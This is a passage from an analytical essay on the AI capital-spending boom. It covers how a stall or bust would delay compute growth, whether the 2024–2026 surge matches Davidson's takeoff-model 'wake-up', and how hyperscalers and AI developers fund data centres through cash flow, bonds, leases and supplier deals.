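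But one company's cut does not stall the whole industry's spending, and borrowing costs have risen most for the weakest borrowers. Over three months, the extra interest that investors demand on bonds for data-centre projects rose by a median of 1.18 percentage points, against 0.18 for the large cloud companies, according to HeadTopics' *AI Debt Selloff Highlights Risks in Data Center Projects*. UBS estimates that neoclouds, the smaller firms such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI compute, account for about 8% of AI capex. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for 80%. Even if every neocloud stopped building, total spending would fall by less than it has recently grown in a typical two months. UBS therefore considers delays and mergers more likely than a broad collapse.

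The large companies are more exposed than they were because they too have begun to rely on borrowing. The rating agency Moody's still expects their capital spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027 but warns that more expensive funding could eventually curb it, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*.

A shock might do less lasting harm to progress than disappointing returns would, because lenders have a reason to come back once prices settle if AI is still improving and customers still want it. They have no such reason if AI has disappointed, so a modeller should expect spending to stay low until the technology changes.

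### Earlier booms

Past investment booms show how large a reversal can be.

| Boom | Peak share of US GDP | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 2.2% | Financial panics, notably in 1873 and 1893 |
| Telecoms | 1.2% in 2000 | A collapse in investment and a mild recession |
| Housing | 6.6% in 2005 | A fall to 3.0% by the end of 2008 and a severe recession |
| Data centres | 3.1% in 2027 (forecast) | |

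The railway figure comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a personal newsletter on the industry, and the others come from Slok. Estimates of nineteenth-century GDP are rough. Goldman's analysts say only that capex in 2027 would be a larger share of GDP than in any technology boom since the railways, which leaves open whether the railways' share was larger.

The panic of 1873 is the clearest case of a financial shock. It began when a bank financing the Northern Pacific Railway, Jay Cooke & Company, failed. Railways became as important as their backers had hoped, but many investors still lost their money.

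Slok is more worried about the speed of the AI boom than about its size. Data-centre capex is on course to rise from 1.4% of GDP in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027, or about 0.85 percentage points a year. Housing investment rose by 0.5 points a year in its fastest phase, and telecoms investment by about 0.15. He warns that spending that rises this fast can fall at a similar pace. With US GDP at $31.5 trillion, that would be a fall of nearly $270 billion a year, and two such years would return the share to its 2025 level.

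Housing investment fell faster than it had risen, from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008. That is more than a percentage point a year, so a reversal at the pace of the boom isn't the worst case.

For the US economy, however, a fall in AI capex would probably do less direct damage than an equal fall in housing did, because most data-centre equipment is imported while houses are built by American builders. Jefferies credits AI-related investment with 1.39 points of the US economy's 2.1% growth in the year to September. Goldman forecasts a contribution of 0.6 points in 2027, or 0.2 excluding semiconductors, according to CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027*, and points out that imported equipment doesn't count towards GDP. Much of the loss would fall on Asian chipmakers. A milder American recession would leave AI's customers with more to spend,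 and Jefferies thinks a slowdown in AI spending could lead the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates, which would make it easier to start building again.

### What a freeze would cost

A rough calculation shows what a stall would do to compute. Take the five companies' capex of $155, 150, 226, 381 and 755 billion in 2022 to 2026, and suppose that everything they buy works for exactly five years and then disappears. At the end of 2026 they own

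155 + 150 + 226 + 381 + 755 = $1,667 billion of capital.

If they freeze spending at $755 billion, by the end of 2030 they own five years' worth:

5 × 755 = $3,775 billion, or 2.3 times as much as in 2026.

If spending instead grows 50% a year, they own

755 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³ + 1.5⁴) = $9,957 billion, or 6 times as much.

The freeze leaves them with 2.6 times less capital than they would have had, a loss of about 0.4 orders of magnitude. From 2030 the frozen stock no longer grows, so only better chips and algorithms can make up the difference. Davidson's estimates imply continuous growth of about 28% a year from each, 56% in total. Catching up therefore takes

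ln(2.64) / 0.56 = 0.97 / 0.56 ≈ 1.7 years.

The same method gives the delay for other paths. The last column shows how much later each one reaches the effective compute that growth of 50% a year would have produced by 2030.

| Spending after 2026 | Stock in 2030 compared with 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 50% a year | 6.0 times | None |
| Follows Goldman's growth rates to 2028, then stays flat | 3.5 times | 0.8 years |
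| Stays at $755 billion | 2.3 times | 1.7 years |
| Halves in 2027, then stays flat | 1.4 times | 3 years |

Even if spending halves, which is about how far housing investment fell, the companies own more equipment in 2030 than in 2026, because the equipment they retire dates from years when budgets were small. The stock would shrink below its 2026 size only if yearly spending stayed under about $333 billion, less than half its present level.

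The delay grows for more distant goals. If growth of 50% a year could somehow continue until 2032, the frozen path would take 3.2 years longer to reach the same level of effective compute. A freeze barely matters for a takeoff in 2028 but could matter a great deal for one in the late 2030s.

Several simplifications affect these numbers:

- A dollar spent in 2030 buys better chips than a dollar spent in 2026, and the growing path spends far more of its money late. Counting this raises the delay from a freeze to about 2.1 years.
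- Buildings and power equipment last much longer than five years. Once the stock stops growing, companies can put new chips into old buildings. If buildings and power equipment now take a third of the budget, moving all of that to chips would eventually recover almost half of the lost compute, measured in orders of magnitude.
- Spending that grew 50% a year would probably push up the price of chips and electricity, so the path without a stall would yield less compute than its dollars suggest.
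- The calculation treats all capex as AI spending and assumes that the largest training run keeps a constant share of the stock.

The figure for 2026 may also be too low. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the year's spending by five technology giants at up to $828 billion. Using that figure does not change the delay from a freeze, because it raises the frozen and growing spending paths by the same proportion.

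### Would software keep improving?

The 1.7-year figure depends on algorithms improving as fast during a stall as before it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time. It predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

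*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, projects that slower growth in compute would delay AI progress by years. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so in this model algorithms improve in proportion to growth in experimental compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete. Whitfill and his co-authors apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks 50% of the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time is delayed by seven years.

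In the frozen-spending example, this assumption roughly doubles the delay. The missing compute also holds back algorithms, and the two paths meet again only when cheaper chips alone have closed the compute gap, which takes 0.97 / 0.28 ≈ 3.5 years. If algorithms instead improve threefold every year, as in the figures Astral Codex Ten used, and a stall doesn't affect them, the delay is only about eight months.

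Little evidence separates these cases. Whitfill and his co-authors checked that time horizons rise steadily with training compute within two families of models, and found a good fit. But that check covers only the effect of more training on a fixed algorithm, not whether algorithms need more experiments to improve, the assumption that produces the long delays. Compute and research staff both grew quickly in the years they studied, so past progress could be due to either. The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems doing research speed up software progress by themselves. A stall that came after AI had learned to do most AI research might therefore cause very little delay.

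### Idle chips and growing revenue

A bust would also leave a lot of equipment behind. The financial historian John Turner calls such episodes "useful bubbles", because society keeps the infrastructure even when investors lose their money, as it did with railways and the internet networks of the 1990s. If AI companies failed, their chips would still work, and a developer with cash could rent them cheaply. That developer could enlarge its biggest training run for several years, even if the world's stock of chips didn't grow, until it reached Davidson's limit of about a tenth of the world's compute. The opportunity would be shorter than it was with railways, because track lasts for decades and most of the chips bought in 2026 would be obsolete or worn out by the early 2030s.

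The simplest objection to the stall view is that customers are paying for AI. Jessica Wachter told Barron's, in the article that Mint republished, that the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI already shows people will pay for it. She considers current investment in data centres not much riskier than an ordinary investment in shares. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budgets. Alphabet and Amazon told investors in the autumn that they would spend more in 2027 than in 2026.

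These are good reasons to doubt that a stall has begun, but the newest evidence is less favourable. In late November OpenAI's revenue was running almost 20% below its target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). Some of the missing customers may have gone to Anthropic or Google, in which case overall demand for AI is fine. But Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay for them, lenders might pull back from the whole industry even while total AI revenue was still growing.

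## Is the capital spending boom since 2024 the predicted wake-up?

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle has risen about fivefold since 2023. In Davidson's model, spending accelerates like this when investors wake up to what AI could be worth. The boom is fast enough to match that wake-up, but it probably began when AI could do much less than the model requires to trigger one. Part of the apparent acceleration also comes from what the figures count.

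### The record

Wachter and Wachter compiled the series below from company filings and forecasts. The growth rates are continuous, to match Davidson's, and the shares of gross world product (GWP) are a quarter of the shares of US GDP.

| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Growth | Share of US GDP | Approximate share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| 2023 | 150 | −3% | 0.5% | 0.14% |
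| 2024 | 226 | 41% | 0.8% | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 381 | 52% | 1.2% | 0.31% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 68% | 2.4% | 0.60% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 37% | 3.4% | 0.84% |

The forecast for 2026 dates from June and is already too low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), a quarterly tally of company results, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They now plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion planned in January. Adding Oracle's $65 billion to the middle of that range brings the five-firm total to about $795 billion, or 2.5% of US GDP and 0.63% of GWP. This raises spending growth in 2026 from 68% to 74%.

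The companies have so far given no figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them that year unless the industry deliberately slows AI development.

### What the series counts

The five companies are a shrinking part of the boom. Wachter and Wachter's series leaves out Chinese companies, xAI and smaller data-centre owners such as CoreWeave. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*. The 2027 plan is nearly as large as Wachter and Wachter's estimate for Amazon. Most of the money goes to AI, judging by Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, which reports that the company's AI unit accounted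 for most of its capital spending in the third quarter. Adding SpaceX to the five companies raises expected growth in capital spending in 2027 from 32% to 44%.

The series also leaves out purchases by private AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it includes much of their compute because they rent it from companies the series covers.

Some data centres don't appear in a company's capex because someone else pays to build them. Meta is paying a fifth of the expected $41 billion combined cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Capex also excludes commitments to spend later. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. These cover several years and include energy and inventory as well as data-centre equipment.

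In the other direction, the series includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), spent $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65%. (Fitzgerald gives 73%, which doesn't match his dollar figures.) His growth rates imply that the rest of Amazon spent about $28 billion, up from $11 billion a year earlier. Excluding that part of Amazon, the four companies' spending still grew by about 77%, so warehouses do not explain the boom.

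UBS expects major technology companies to spend more than $600 billion on AI-related capex in 2026, the news agency ANI reported in October. If UBS is counting roughly the same four companies, that would be at least four-fifths of their total capex.

Definitions of capex also differ. Reports of Amazon's third-quarter capex range from $75.8 billion to $78.7 billion, partly because Fitzgerald includes certain leases. Microsoft is a bigger problem because its 2025 figure covers the year to June 2025, while the $170 billion it now expects to spend is for calendar 2026, so its growth is measured over eighteen months instead of twelve. Leaving Microsoft out only lowers growth in 2026 from 74% to 68%.

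Ordinary spending, unrelated to AI, affects the boom's growth pattern more than its size. Suppose that half of the $155 billion spent in 2022 was ordinary spending and that this amount has stayed the same since. AI spending then grew 72% in 2024 and 71% in 2025, and would grow 80% in 2026 on the June forecast. On this assumption, growth in AI spending has accelerated little, and growth in the published totals sped up mainly because AI became a larger part of them.

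The assumption is only a guess, and it doesn't show that AI spending grew as fast before 2023. The total fell that year because Amazon cut its capex by $11 billion, probably in large part on warehouses and logistics. The other four companies' spending rose from $91 billion to $97 billion.

### How the models compare

| Model | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | The cost of the largest training run grows 28% a year | About 88% a year from 2016 to 2024 |
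| Full Takeoff Model | Once AI can do 6% of tasks, chip spending grows 22% a year until it reaches 10% of GWP | Capex grew 41–74% a year, probably starting below 6% of tasks, and has reached 0.6% of GWP |
| GATE | AI investment jumps to 24% of GWP in 2025 | Capex was about 0.3% of GWP in 2025 |

Bio Anchors clearly predicted too little growth in spending. GATE predicted far too much spending, all at once, whereas companies started low and have repeatedly raised their plans. They seem to be learning what AI is worth as they go.

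Wachter and Wachter fitted their own model to this series, so the series can't test that model in the same way. The 2026 results come too early to show whether spending will fall if productivity doesn't jump again.

The 22% growth in Davidson's model is in chips rather than dollars. He wrote in the *Takeoff speeds report* that he would be surprised by growth below 10% or above 40%. Dollar growth of 68% could be consistent with 22% growth in chips if prices rose enough, and components have become more expensive.

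Higher prices probably explain only part of the difference. Europe 2031 estimates that global AI compute is growing about 2.2-fold a year, a continuous rate of 79%. If FLOP per dollar improves by 28% a year, as Davidson found for graphics processors, the quantity of chips is growing by about 51% a year. That is still above his range, but it covers only AI chips, and chipmakers can make more of those by making fewer other chips. When Davidson wrote, the market for AI chips was already growing by about 30% a year, but he gave that figure little weight because he suspected that AI chips were displacing others. Total chip output could therefore be growing much more slowly than AI chip output.

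The five companies would have to spend sixteen times as large a share of GWP to reach the model's 10% ceiling. If their capex kept growing at the 2026 pace, they would reach it in about four years, instead of the fifteen that Davidson's 22% implies.

### Could AI do 6% of cognitive tasks?

Davidson estimated in his 2023 summary that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, based on valuations of the AI market of only $10 billion to $100 billion. In his model, investors wake up when AI can automate 6% of these tasks, which corresponds to about $3 trillion a year, or 2.4% of today's gross world product. Capital spending began to rise sharply within about a year of his estimate.

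The economic data offer little evidence that AI jumped from under 1% to 6% in the meantime. In October 2026, UBS found little clear evidence that AI had raised overall productivity or displaced many workers, and estimated that AI's effect on the unemployment rate was 0.2 percentage points or less. Employment had fallen by 1.4% in a group of high-technology industries that includes software. This may be an early sign of automation, but those industries are a small part of the economy.

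This evidence is indirect because Davidson's trigger depends on what AI could readily do, and firms may be slow to use AI. The delay matters less for judging what AI could do at the start of 2024. If AI could readily do 6% of tasks then, firms have had more than two years to make changes that should take one year, and at least some of that $3 trillion should be visible by now.

The model's own numbers also put the trigger later. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 6% of tasks when the largest training run reaches about 5 × 10^30 effective FLOP. His figure for the largest publicly known run in mid-2022 is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, that run was worth about

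2 × 10^24 × 3² ≈ 2 × 10^25 effective FLOP.

If this grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten used, it reaches about 7 × 10^26 at the start of 2024 and 3 × 10^29 in mid-2026. So when the surge in spending began, the largest run was nearly four orders of magnitude below the trigger, and in mid-2026 it was still more than one order of magnitude short.

Davidson may have set the training requirements too high, in which case AI passed 6% of tasks sooner. On his curve, going from 6% to 20% takes 1.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or about fifteen months at this pace. But if AI passed 6% at the start of 2024, it could readily have automated a fifth of the world's cognitive work by spring 2025, which is hard to reconcile with what UBS found eighteen months later.

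The surge therefore probably came before AI could do 6% of tasks. This is evidence against the 6% figure in Davidson's code more than against his argument, since he allows that impressive demonstrations could convince investors early.

### Four explanations

Davidson's account of a full wake-up is right that buyers want more capacity than suppliers can provide. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering capacity. According to Hargreaves Lansdown, the rents SpaceX charges for compute keep rising. If investors still doubted AI, money would probably run short before data centres did.

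The cost of the largest training run is less useful for identifying a wake-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that it rose from about $10 million in mid-2022 to about $500 million by early 2026. Capex rose about fivefold, so the run's cost relative to capex rose about tenfold, or roughly 65% a year. Davidson expected the largest run's share of chips to grow by 75% a year after a wake-up, and by about 55% a year until 2030 without one. The estimates of training costs are too rough to distinguish between these two rates.

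A stronger objection to calling the boom a full wake-up is that the companies describe a much smaller payoff than Davidson did. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says AWS could bring in $1 trillion of revenue a year within five to ten years, far less than the tens of trillions Davidson had in mind. Fitzgerald also counted mentions of superintelligence in the companies' results presentations and found none for Amazon or Alphabet. Executives may believe more than they tell shareholders, but they mostly defend the spending as a response to demand for cloud services, and a company could do that without expecting AI to take over most cognitive work.

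### Have only technology companies woken up?

The capital spending figures reflect the decisions of a few chief executives, so they can't show whether the governments and militaries in Davidson's wake-up have changed their minds. Those executives have clearly changed their priorities. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish financial site hisse.net.

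Even within the industry, companies with similar-looking budgets may have quite different expectations of AI. *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, an essay in an investor's newsletter, singles out Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave for spending so heavily that only the pursuit of AGI (AI that can do virtually all cognitive work) could explain it. That claim seems too strong, since CoreWeave can make money by renting out chips even if its customers never build AGI.

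At first sight, shareholders seem less convinced than executives. Finance.ua reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta lost nearly $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results. Alphabet had its worst single-day fall ever, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026).

The bad news went beyond AI spending. Google's search revenue grew 12%, when analysts had expected 15%, and Amazon's advertising sales also disappointed. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after its results, and SpaceX's rose 8% after it forecast that its quarterly capex would roughly double. Investors seem willing to pay for AI when they can see sales growing fast enough, which makes their support more conditional than the permanent switch in Davidson's model.

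### Or is this the old trend?

Rapid growth in AI spending doesn't prove that investors have only just noticed AI, because spending was growing quickly long before 2024. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on an early version of Davidson's framework, estimates that spending on the largest training runs had grown by about half an order of magnitude (more than threefold) a year over the previous decade. The slides forecast slower growth during takeoff, about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, because budgets and the supply of chips would limit it.

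On this reading, spending on AI compute grew exponentially for years but was too small to show in the accounts of companies that also spent $150 billion a year on other things. By 2024 it was large enough to noticeably raise their total spending. The roughly steady growth that remains after subtracting ordinary spending supports this reading. So does the AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast that global AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. The forecast almost exactly matches Europe 2031's estimate without a separate wake-up, although the boom was already a year old when it was published.

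The answer depends partly on which trend one extends. Davidson cited extrapolations in which the AI chip market grew from about $20 billion to $300 billion by 2030. Alphabet says that 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment. If the four largest companies spent the same share of all their capex this way, the total would be about $475 billion in 2026. Not all of that would go to AI chips, but it suggests that the market has reached the 2030 level years early, which is a sharp break from the trend Davidson cited.

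Past a certain scale, even continuing the old spending trend requires a partial wake-up, because somebody has to decide that AI is worth the money. A company can raise the cost of a training run from $1 million to $10 million without asking its shareholders. Increasing spending just as fast from $150 billion to $800 billion means giving up buybacks and explaining negative cash flow to investors.

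### Or a bubble?

The boom is a bubble if companies are spending more than AI will earn. That is possible, given the weak evidence of productivity gains and the precedents of the railways and telecoms. The growth of cloud revenue is evidence against a bubble. AWS revenue rose 39% in the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure grew 48% and Google Cloud more than doubled. However, Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on large commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose ability to pay depends on their own sales and investors.

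Potlogea and Ho argued in June 2025 that if GATE is even close to right, AI investment was too conservative rather than a bubble. Spending has roughly doubled since then but is still far below GATE's optimum.

A bubble and a wake-up can also happen together, if investors recognise that AI matters but overestimate how soon it will pay off. Davidson's model leaves out this possibility.

The best explanation is probably that technology companies woke up early, when AI could do well under 6% of tasks, and sped up spending that was already growing fast. A modeller who accepts this should not simply set the trigger to 2024 and raise every growth rate at once, because much of the technology companies' response has already happened, while everyone else, including governments and militaries, may not have begun to respond.

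### What would settle it

Total spending in 2027 will be informative, because the explanations imply quite different amounts for the five companies:

- If AI spending keeps growing at about 75% a year on top of unchanged ordinary spending, they will spend about $1.6 trillion.
- Wachter and Wachter's estimate is $1.09 trillion, which would be growth of 32% over the latest plans for 2026.
- Growth at Davidson's 22%, with no change in chip prices, would bring the total to about $990 billion.

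If the total were near $1 trillion, the fast trend would have broken, and prices would help to explain why. If the rent for a given chip keeps rising while spending slows, buyers still want more chips than factories can make, as Davidson expects after a wake-up. If rents fall and companies leave new capacity idle, demand has weakened, and a bubble becomes more likely.

How the companies react to disappointing sales would be a harder test. Firms that expect AI to be worth tens of trillions of dollars should keep building through a bad year if they can find the money. If they cut back as soon as cloud growth slows, even though AI is still improving, they were probably investing in it as an ordinary business.

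It will take longer to learn whether a second wake-up is coming. Once AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, the effect should start to appear in productivity statistics and wages. If defence ministries, governments and chipmakers then sharply raise their spending, the boom since 2024 was only the technology industry's part of the event that Davidson described. If spending carries on much as before, most of the investors who were going to respond had already done so, and a model that adds another jump at 6% will predict too fast a takeoff.

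## Who pays: revenue or outside capital

Spending in 2027 could be closer to $1 trillion or $1.6 trillion, depending partly on who is willing to pay. AI companies can buy chips with their revenue or with money from lenders and shareholders. These sources can grow at very different rates, so a model that combines them may miss the point at which spending has to slow down.

### The budget constraint

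In any year, the AI industry's budget for compute has to satisfy

B = ρR + F

- B is the compute budget.
- R is revenue.
- ρ is the share of revenue left for compute after wages, electricity and other costs.
- F is outside funds, meaning new borrowing and share sales minus interest, repayments and payouts to shareholders.

If F is zero and ρ is constant, the budget grows at the same rate as sales. With outside money it can grow faster, as long as investors expect sales to catch up.

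Suppose an industry has $100 billion in annual revenue, spends half of its revenue on compute, and increases its sales by 50% a year. Using only its own money, it can raise its compute budget from $50 billion to $75 billion, then $113 billion, then $169 billion. To double the budget every year instead, it needs $25 billion from investors in the first year, $88 billion in the second and $231 billion in the third, when they pay for 58% of a $400 billion budget. If investors refuse in the third year, the budget falls from $200 billion to $169 billion, even though sales are still growing by 50% a year.

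None of the five views includes this constraint in its model. Cotra, METR and Gan fix the path in advance, Davidson ties budgets to GWP, and GATE's planner can invest without a lender's agreement. Wachter and Wachter come closest to raising the problem. They observe at the outset that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending. But they assume that capital is always available at a fixed return, so a firm in their model can spend more than it earns for years without getting into financial trouble.

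### Cash from older businesses

Most of the money for data centres has so far come from advertising, online shopping and software. Analysts therefore compare capex with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it pays for equipment. ICICI Bank Research, whose figures NDTV Profit reported, finds that capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was a little over a third of operating cash flow in 2018–2021 and 45% in 2022–2025. It projects 90% for 2026 and 104% for 2027.

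The companies have almost reached the 2027 figure already. In the first nine months of 2026 they generated $542.9 billion and spent $556.9 billion on capex, or 103%, as Murugaboopathy reported in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (2026). A year earlier the ratio was about 66%. Capex doubled in that year, and the increase splits into two parts:

2.01 = 1.29 × 1.56

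Operating cash flow grew by a factor of 1.29, and the share spent on capex grew by a factor of 1.56. That share can't keep growing at this rate. If cash flow grew 29% again and capex doubled again, the companies would spend 160% of their operating cash flow on capex and have to find more than a third of the money elsewhere.

The ratio of capex to cash flow is a bit like the largest training run's share of chips in Davidson's model, which can rise quickly for a few years until it reaches a limit. If investors stopped the capex ratio from rising further, capex would grow only as fast as cash flow, which has recently grown at a continuous rate of about 25% a year. That is close to the 22% Davidson expects after the wake-up, although his reason is the supply of chips.

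The five companies first helped fund the increase in capex by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, which covered about a quarter of the increase. They have little left to cut from shareholder payouts except $37 billion of dividends.

Individual companies also differ widely from the average. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that in the third quarter free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was negative $33.5 billion at Amazon and positive $18.6 billion at Microsoft. Alphabet's was negative $9.1 billion, partly because it paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up an inventory of its own AI chips for sale. The rating agency S&P expects the five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and to recover by 2029.

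### How much can they borrow?

The large cloud companies issued just over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). According to The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*, the five companies had sold more than $370.7 billion of bonds in 2026 by 4 November, about a fifth of all investment-grade bonds sold by US companies that year. Their capex exceeded their cash flow by only $14 billion in the first nine months, so they presumably used much of the rest of the money to repay older debt, build up cash and invest in AI developers.

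Goldman Sachs expects bonds to fund 35% of hyperscaler capex in 2027. Its capex forecasts imply about $1.25 trillion of spending that year, which would require about $440 billion of bonds. The bond market could probably absorb that, but not many more years of rapid growth. If capex grew 50% a year and reached $3.8 trillion in 2030, funding 35% of it would take $1.3 trillion of bonds, or about 70% of all the investment-grade bonds that US companies sold in the first ten months of 2026.

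Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, cites a London equity analyst who gives a similar share and expects Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than the cash they generate. The total looks too low, because these companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026 alone. If their cash flow is no higher than the analyst expects, the shortfall will also be larger.

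Estimates of total AI-related borrowing in 2026, including by smaller companies, vary with the kinds of debt they count. ICICI Bank Research puts the total at $489–570 billion. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also cites a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion.

ICICI Bank Research warns of "reverse crowding out", in which AI companies compete with governments for long-term loans and push up interest rates for both. It compares about $500 billion of AI debt with the US Treasury's $424 billion of net borrowing at 20 to 30 years. This seems to overstate the pressure, because $500 billion is roughly the bank's estimate for AI debt of all maturities, and only 23% of the hyperscalers' bonds are very long-term.

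The bank expects AI borrowing to peak in 2027 and then ease as AI investments begin to earn money. It also expects the five companies' capex to grow only from $1.18 trillion in 2028 to $1.21 trillion in 2030. In that forecast, the companies can fund their own spending again partly because it has almost stopped growing.

### Borrowing that stays off the balance sheet

Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will fund more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' additional compute between 2025 and 2028. Much of this capital comes through developers, infrastructure funds and private lenders who own the buildings and rent them to technology companies, so the companies' accounts show only part of it.

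His main example is Hyperion, Meta's data centre in Louisiana, which costs about $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion, so debt pays for about 90% of the project. Meta has agreed to five successive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, and can leave at each renewal. If it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference.

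Lenders therefore rely on Meta's credit, but under current accounting rules Meta doesn't yet list the future rent or the guarantee among its debts. This arrangement costs Meta at least one percentage point of extra interest, or more than $5 billion over the life of the bond. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it more like a software company than an owner of infrastructure, and adding the debt to its accounts could threaten that valuation. He cites Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion is not on their balance sheets.

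AI developers depend even more on the hyperscalers' credit. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and could not finance such projects alone. When they rent compute from Amazon or Microsoft, they are in effect borrowing on the larger company's credit.

### Suppliers who fund their customers

Developers also raise money from the companies that sell them compute. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow if milestones are met.

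Other arrangements tie the money directly to chips. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes an Amazon credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers compute. A separate entity bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That entity has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps Google develop those chips, guarantees $29 billion of it.

When a supplier invests in its own customer, it is easy to count the same money twice. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud, Amazon reports $5 billion of revenue, although no customer outside the industry has paid anything. A modeller can avoid this by treating chipmakers, cloud companies and developers as one firm. Revenue (R) then includes only what outside customers pay, and outside capital (F) includes only what outside investors put in.

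Circular deals inflate the sales of cloud and chip companies more than those of AI developers, whose revenue comes mostly from users and businesses. Developers' sales are therefore better evidence of demand for AI.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing. Companies can usually leave figures for part of a year unaudited.

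| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | Annual accounts, audited |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | Company filing, probably unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | Company figures, probably unaudited |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion, or $13.5 billion with stock-based pay | Press reports, unaudited |

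The Anthropic figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, and the third-quarter figures from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The higher OpenAI loss comes from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value.

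The two companies' revenues are not directly comparable because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

OpenAI relies heavily on outside money. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Dina reports that it expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. Adding revenue and cash burn gives a rough figure for what OpenAI spends:

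- In 2026, 35 + 45 = $80 billion, with investors paying for 56%.
- In 2027, 105 + 40 = $145 billion, with investors paying for 28%.

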